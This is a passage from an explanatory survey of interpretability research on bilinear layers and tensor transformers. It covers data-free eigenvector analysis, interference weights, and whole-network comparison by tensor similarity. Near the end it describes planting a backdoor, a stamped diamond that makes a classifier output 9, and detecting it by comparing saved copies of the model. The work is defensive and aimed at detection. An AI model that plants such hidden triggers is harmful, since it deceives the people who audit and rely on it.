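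Dooms has since tried to make the dictionary readable from its weights. An ordinary SAE reconstructs the activations x, whereas a *bilinear autoencoder* reconstructs the table of their pairwise products, xxᵀ. Each of its features has the form xᵀMx, so a researcher can decompose M into eigenvectors without running any data. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) trained such autoencoders on the activations of a small Qwen language model. They used the autoencoders' weights to choose three-dimensional slices of the activations, then plotted real text in those slices to see its shape. The first digits of years, for example, formed an off-centre circle, which an ordinary SAE would need several directions to cover. They inspected about 50 candidates and displayed the most interesting ones, though roughly half of all the candidates had some curved or clustered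 structure.

Autoencoders trained from different random seeds were more than 99% similar when Dooms and Gauderis compared their reconstructions as a whole. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training favoured sparse features. Individual features agreed by only 15 to 50%, but the overall spaces they covered agreed by more than 90% when the sparsity settings were similar. Dooms and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers should worry less about which set of features is true and more about which is interpretable.

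Bilinear autoencoders can be analysed without data, but training them still requires it. A researcher also reads the autoencoder's weights rather than Qwen's, so the weights describe how Qwen represents things, not how its layers compute those representations. Both papers leave it to future work to test whether changing these features changes the model's behaviour as expected.

### Merged features

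Even with a well-chosen output direction, one eigenvector may represent several things. Pearce and colleagues saw this with the digit 1, where the positive and negative parts of an eigenvector represented 1s at different slants. They also reason that if every digit filled just one quarter of the image, a single eigenvector would probably contain an unrelated pattern in each quarter.

The reason is simple. Let a and b be two feature directions that never occur in the same input. An eigenvector that points along a + b contributes in proportion to

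(a·x + b·x)² = (a·x)² + (b·x)² + 2(a·x)(b·x)

and the last term is always zero on real data. Merging the two features costs the network nothing, so training has no reason to keep them apart. Pearce and colleagues expect this to be common in language, where most features are absent from any given sentence.

When Pearce and colleagues shifted the digits around during training, they found the opposite problem, a feature split between eigenvectors. Similar patterns appeared at different positions in several eigenvectors. Dictionary learning on the bilinear tensor itself, which they propose in the ICLR paper, could help with split features. It is less clear how the weights alone could separate features that never occur in the same input, because the information about which features occur together is in the data.

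### Connections that never matter

The same gap affects how researchers rank eigenvectors. An eigenvector's average contribution is its eigenvalue times the average of (e·x)², and the weights supply only the eigenvalue. An eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 contributes 0.01 if inputs rarely point along it and the average is 0.01. One with eigenvalue 0.1 contributes 0.1, ten times as much, if its average is 1. In the digit classifiers, the rankings by eigenvalue and by average activation roughly agreed, since the eigenvector with the highest average activation often had the largest or second-largest eigenvalue. The rankings may agree less in language models.

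A table of interactions between features can also contain entries that arise only because feature directions overlap. Language models appear to store more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*, so some overlap is unavoidable. Suppose a layer multiplies negation by praise with a coefficient of 1, and a "restaurant" feature has an overlap of 0.2 with praise and none with negation. The table will then also contain an interaction of 0.2 between negation and restaurants, although the layer has no separate rule about restaurants.

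Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections *interference weights*. They suspect these may be the fundamental bottleneck in reading whole circuits from weights, and say that avoiding them was a main reason Anthropic turned to explaining one input at a time. Their evidence came from toy networks, but Anthropic researchers later found interference weights in a one-layer language model too (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). They rewrote that model as 331 million direct connections between tokens, features and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favoured "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data.

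Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on predictions raised the model's loss by only 0.01. But choosing which ones to remove took about 537 million tokens of text, and removing the numerically smallest weights instead worked far worse. Even after such filtering, tens of millions of connections remained for one layer.

That model had ordinary ReLU neurons, so these figures don't carry over directly to bilinear layers, but the geometry does. The SAE dictionaries that Pearce and colleagues used also hold more features than the layer has activations, so the features must overlap. Working with eigenvectors avoids the table of overlapping features, but researchers still need to know which inputs occur.

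Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. An explanation of ordinary behaviour should leave out connections that never matter on ordinary inputs, but a study of attacks should include them, because an attacker can choose inputs that make them matter, as the edge-pixel masks did. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples. They lean towards ignoring these weights in alignment work but are not fully convinced that this is safe.

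### Simpler, or only easier to take apart?

A sceptic could grant all the positive results and still doubt that bilinear layers learn anything simpler than other layers do. Perhaps ReLU networks contain the same structure and merely lack a convenient decomposition. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, compared the two directly. They first analysed an idealised form of training, with small starting weights and a squared-error loss, in which the strength cᵢ of each component of the interaction matrix changes as

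dcᵢ/dt = −(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)(cᵢ − sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the strength the component should have, and aᵢ and bᵢ measure how far the weights already point along it. No other component appears in the equation, so the network learns or unlearns each one separately.

In one experiment, the researchers trained networks to compute the sum of two interactions, one between x₁ and x₂ and the other between x₂ and x₃, then tried to delete the first by removing neurons. They could erase nearly all of it from the bilinear network while keeping over 90% of the second, but in the ReLU network both declined together because most neurons contributed to both. In another experiment, they trained networks to step from each of 400 points on a circle to the next. When they applied the learned step repeatedly, the bilinear network stayed accurate for about 80 steps and the ReLU network for fewer than 10.

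These results suggest that bilinear layers can learn more separable structure, but the tasks favour them. The target in the deletion experiment is a bilinear function, which a bilinear network can represent exactly but a ReLU network can only approximate. Nema and colleagues limit their claim to tasks with algebraic structure and say the results don't directly carry over to perception or open-ended problems.

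SwiGLU networks came close to the bilinear one in the circle experiment, so most of the benefit there seems to come from multiplying two maps, which most current language models already do. A developer who replaced SwiGLU layers with bilinear ones would therefore have little reason to expect a tidier computation, but researchers could decompose it exactly.

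## Can the method reach deep networks and the models people use?

*Tensor Methods for Language Models* treats the need to change a model's layers as the main practical obstacle to Pearce's approach. To make LLaMA-3-8B bilinear, a developer would have to replace all 32 of its MLP layers and, according to the survey, retrain the model from scratch. Parameter decomposition avoids this obstacle because it works on ordinary architectures. For bilinear layers, the size of the obstacle depends on how much performance a bilinear model loses and whether developers can convert existing models.

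### What a bilinear model costs

In the ICLR paper, Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer language models with about 30 million parameters on TinyStories, changing only the type of MLP layer. They compared the final losses, where lower is better, after equal numbers of epochs (passes through the data) and after equal training time:

| | Bilinear | Gated ReLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal epochs | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
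| Equal time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer epochs, but each epoch took longer, so the advantage almost disappeared at equal training time. Pearce and colleagues note that more efficient GPU code could change this. The gap would also matter more if data were scarce. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, warn that repeating the same data may not close the gap, because extra epochs helped their ReLU networks but not always their bilinear ones.

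Converting an existing model is much cheaper than training a new one. The Swish function in a SwiGLU layer has an adjustable form,

Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(βx)

and current models mostly use β = 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid always equals ½, so the function becomes x/2 and the layer becomes bilinear. Pearce and colleagues applied this to TinyLlama-1.1B, a model that its developers had trained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million, all on a single GPU. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than in a copy that received the same extra training with β unchanged, and the gap was still shrinking. A difference of 0.05 means that the converted model gave the correct next token about 5% less probability on (geometric) average. In a shorter run for the 2024 preprint, Pearce and colleagues found that setting β to 0 at once worked as well as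 lowering it gradually.

The survey is therefore too pessimistic about training from scratch, at least for a model of this size. However, the researchers measured only the loss, so the converted model may have lost particular abilities or may compute some things differently from the original. An auditor who reads the converted model's weights would need further evidence to apply the findings to the model people use.

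### Replacing attention as well

Bilinear MLP layers still leave the nonlinearity in attention. Ordinary attention scores each pair of positions in a text with a dot product, then applies softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Softmax uses exponentials, so it prevents an exact reading of the weights much as ReLU does. *Bilinear attention* computes two scores for each pair of positions and multiplies them:

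weight(s, t) = (q_s · k_t)(q′_s · k′_t)

Each q and k is a linear function of the activations at one position, so the attention weight is a polynomial of degree four. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that multiplying it by the information that attention moves gives a polynomial of degree five. A transformer with both replacements is called a *tensor transformer*.

Logan Riggs, an independent researcher and one of their co-authors, tested in 2026 whether bilinear layers make language models worse by training four models of about 500 million parameters. The models combined SwiGLU or bilinear MLP layers with ordinary or bilinear attention. Changing the MLP layers made almost no difference, but the fully bilinear model needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. The comparison was rough because bilinear attention added about 10% more parameters, and Riggs assumed that both kinds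 of attention would run equally fast, although ordinary attention benefited from optimised GPU code. Riggs personally estimated that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than ordinary attention.

The tensor versions did much worse in earlier runs at about the size of GPT-2 small, which has roughly 120 million parameters. Riggs suspects this was because the borrowed training settings suited small models with ordinary attention, not because the tensor versions improve with scale. Without a proper study of how the gap changes with size, neither result is strong evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

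Bilinear attention could save computation on long texts. The product of two dot products of length d equals one dot product of length d², so the model can keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing every pair of positions. This takes less arithmetic than ordinary attention once the text is longer than about d² tokens, or 16,384 for a typical d of 128. But the table of attention weights has rank at most d², which limits the patterns the model can form over longer texts.

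Some other common components aren't polynomial, so they don't fit into a tensor network. One is the normalisation of the q and k vectors, which left a small part of each of Riggs's models outside the network. Another is the step in many large models that chooses a few specialised sub-networks to process each token.

### A compromise on the nonlinearity

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, tried to keep the performance of a gated layer without losing the bilinear eigenvectors. Their function, *Signed Quadratic Shrink*, takes the place of Swish. With the settings they used, it is

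σ(x) = (x − 0.01 · sign(x)) / (1 + 0.5|x|)

This function is close to x for small inputs and levels off near 2 or −2 for large ones. On Fashion-MNIST, networks using it reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for bilinear networks and 86.8% for SwiGLU. In small language models trained on TinyStories, the final loss was 1.902 with this function, 1.904 with SwiGLU and 1.907 with the bilinear version. These differences in loss are tiny, and Abohwo and Mosen averaged only their image results over several runs.

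Abohwo and Mosen also computed eigenvectors from the weights of a one-layer image classifier, ignoring the nonlinearity. The most important ones had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear network. Abohwo and Mosen report no such comparison for SwiGLU, so the similarity may have little to do with their function. The eigenvectors also no longer add up to the layer's output, so the compromise loses the exactness that distinguished Pearce's method from its rivals. If the second map produces 4, for example, their function reduces it to 1.33, and the bilinear reading overstates that neuron's contribution threefold.

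### Why eigenvectors multiply with depth

A cheap bilinear model would be of limited use if researchers could read only one layer at a time. In the 2024 preprint, Pearce and colleagues tried the obvious extension to deeper networks. Take an output direction in the last layer and find its eigenvectors eᵢ. Each eᵢ is a direction in the output of the previous layer, so it can serve as an output direction there and has its own eigenvectors fᵢⱼ. For two layers,

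output = Σᵢ λᵢ (Σⱼ μᵢⱼ (fᵢⱼ · x)²)²

where λ and μ are the eigenvalues in the two layers. The preprint's digit classifiers had 300 activations per layer. At that width, each output has 300 eigenvectors in the last layer, and each of those has 300 in the layer before, which makes 90,000. A third layer brings the total to 27 million.

The two-layer result was still readable because most digits had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvector in the second layer. For the digit 6, the positive eigenvector relied on sharp lines specific to a 6, and the negative one responded to vague 6-like shapes. Pearce and colleagues suggest that this helps the network reject other digits that roughly resemble a 6, since they would trigger the negative eigenvector but lack the sharp lines needed to outweigh it. They expect the technique to be useful for toy models but not to scale to large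 ones without improvement.

Keeping only the largest eigenvalues at each layer would shorten the list, but a layer's weights don't show how much later layers use its outputs. Suppose a first layer computes h₁ = 10x₁² and h₂ = x₂², and a second computes 0.001h₁² + h₂². From the first layer alone, h₁ looks ten times as important as h₂. But the whole network computes 0.1x₁⁴ + x₂⁴, where the coefficient of the x₂ term is ten times that of the x₁ term.

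### Treating the stack as one object

Dooms and colleagues therefore analyse all the layers together. Their architecture, which they call a *χ-net*, is a stack of bilinear layers whose biases enter as a constant 1 appended to each layer's input. Each layer multiplies two copies of its input, so the number of copies doubles with every layer, and a three-layer network unfolds into a tree that takes eight copies of the original input. For a network of width 256, a single table representing this tree would need about 256⁸, or 18 billion billion, entries for each output. But all the copies of a layer are identical, so the researchers need to store only one small table per layer.

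Their algorithm first works upwards from the input. It splits each layer's table into a remainder and a part with perpendicular rows of length one, then multiplies the remainder into the next layer. This *orthogonalisation* leaves the network's function unchanged but moves all the differences in scale to the final matrix. In the example above, the factor of 10 would move up and combine with the 0.001.

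The algorithm then works back down from the output. At each connection between layers, it computes a matrix that measures how much each direction contributes to the whole network's table. *Diagonalisation* finds the eigenvectors of this matrix, which rank the directions by importance, and *truncation* removes the least important ones.

Dooms and colleagues tested this on a three-layer network that reads house numbers from street photographs with about 85% accuracy. They could remove about 70% of the dimensions between layers without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. Layer-by-layer decomposition missed this structure. By one measure, it gave 83 to 229 important dimensions at the four connections, whereas the whole-network method gave 2 to 13.

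In the first two layers, interactions with the constant 1 accounted for about 90% of the norm of the interaction matrices. These interactions are the linear terms that biases create, so the two layers were almost linear. The researchers could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors directly back to the pixels, where the leading ones looked like digits.

This makes the experiment a weak test of depth. If the early layers are nearly linear, most of the nonlinear computation happens in one layer, which Pearce's original method could already handle. The accuracy figures fit this reading, since a one-layer χ-net did almost as well as a three-layer one:

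| Layers | χ-net | ReLU baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

The χ-nets were also 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than the ReLU networks at every depth, although the paper's abstract describes their accuracy as equal.

If the algorithm discards little enough at each connection, truncation provably changes the network's full table by at most a chosen fraction of its size. But this limit applies to the weights, and Dooms and colleagues leave a limit on the loss to future work. A small change in the table could still change how the network classifies a particular image.

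The guarantee also becomes harder to use as networks get deeper, because it divides the permitted squared error among all the connections in the unfolded tree. A three-layer network has 15 of these connections, but a stack of 32 layers would have about 8.6 billion, so the rule would allow almost no truncation at any of them. Actual errors may be far smaller than the limit, but the researcher has to measure them on data to find out. Width is a separate problem because the algorithm's memory use grows with the cube of the width. At LLaMA-3-8B's width of 4,096, a single layer's table would take about 275 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

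### Comparing whole networks

Some questions about a deep network don't require a readable list of its parts, such as whether further training has changed what the network computes. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues designed *tensor similarity*, published in May 2026, to answer that question. It extends cosine similarity from vectors to whole networks by multiplying the matching entries of the two networks' tables, adding up the products and dividing by the sizes of both tables. A result of 1 means that the networks compute the same function, apart from a positive scaling factor.

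Raw weights are a poor basis for this comparison because swapping W and V changes the weights but not the function. For the AND gate, the lists of w and v entries before and after the swap have a cosine similarity of 0. Tensor similarity therefore makes each layer's table symmetric before the comparison.

The full tables are too large to write out, so the calculation goes through the two networks, A and B, one layer at a time. It starts with G as the identity matrix and updates it at every layer:

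G_new = P_A [(W_A G W_Bᵀ) ⊙ (V_A G V_Bᵀ) + (W_A G V_Bᵀ) ⊙ (V_A G W_Bᵀ)] P_Bᵀ

The first term inside the brackets compares W with W and V with V. The second compares W with V and V with W, which accounts for swaps. The diagonal of the final G adds up to the product of the two tables, up to a constant that cancels when the product is divided by the tables' sizes.

For deeper networks, this procedure makes each layer symmetric separately, because doing it for the whole table would require writing the table out. It can therefore miss that two networks compute the same function. Suppose one two-layer network computes x₁² and x₂² and then multiplies them, while another computes x₁x₂ and then squares it. Both output x₁²x₂², but the formula above gives them a similarity of 0. A score of 1 still guarantees that two deep networks compute the same function, but networks with a low score may do so too.

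The main safety test involved a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger activates. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues first trained a one-layer classifier on house numbers. They then continued training with a small black diamond stamped on 10% of the images, all of which they labelled 9. The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images remained at 81%. The researchers compared saved copies of the network from before and after the change. For each measure of similarity, they subtracted the average similarity across the two periods from the average within them, so a larger number means a clearer separation:

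| What they compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, score for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Testing on triggered images worked best, but a real auditor wouldn't know the trigger. Among the methods that don't need the trigger, tensor similarity gave the clearest signal and also pointed to the affected digit. But it did not reveal the diamond, and it relied on copies of the model from before the attack, which someone who receives only the finished model wouldn't have. The researchers acknowledge that they demonstrated detection more thoroughly than they traced changes to the components responsible.

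They also applied the measure to 101 saved copies of a two-layer tensor transformer with attention but no MLP layers. It showed sharper transitions during training than the other measures did. The model had only 2.9 million parameters, so this result shows that the calculation works with attention, but not that it works at scale.

### Is the comparison free of data?

Tensor similarity needs no dataset, but it does assume something about the inputs. In the version they use, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues weight the table so that, for a single layer, the result matches the average agreement between two networks' outputs on Gaussian inputs, which are lists of independent random numbers with the same typical size. Real images don't fit this description, since neighbouring pixels are usually similar and some pixels hardly vary.

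The researchers checked how much this matters by training small networks to find the second-highest of four numbers drawn from nine distributions. For eight of the distributions, the correlation between tensor similarity and the similarity of the networks' outputs was above 0.9. The correlation fell to 0.61 for the ninth, where the last number was always −10, so that number was almost never the answer and many weights had no effect on the result.

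That exception may resemble real language models more than the other eight cases do, because ordinary text never uses many of a language model's connections. Counting those unused connections helps in a search for backdoors. But the Gaussian average can still dilute a change that affects only a few input directions, so a score slightly below 1 doesn't rule out a backdoor.

### What remains unread

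These tools have not yet made a realistic tensor transformer understandable. Later in 2026, after the tensor similarity paper, Riggs reported being unable to interpret even one the size of GPT-2 small. Riggs tried to reverse-engineer a language task and some toy algorithmic tasks, and found them very difficult despite all the architecture's advantages.

Riggs nevertheless urges researchers who study models with fewer than a billion parameters to use tensor transformers. Riggs argues that these are easier to interpret because linear algebra can analyse them, so anyone who cannot explain how one performs a task is fundamentally confused. Riggs suggests that smaller models built for a single job, such as running an electricity grid, might justify a higher training cost if people could understand them well enough to rely on them, and doesn't think the main benefit would come from converting frontier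 models. Riggs concedes that nobody can present tensor transformers as a safe alternative until researchers can interpret one.
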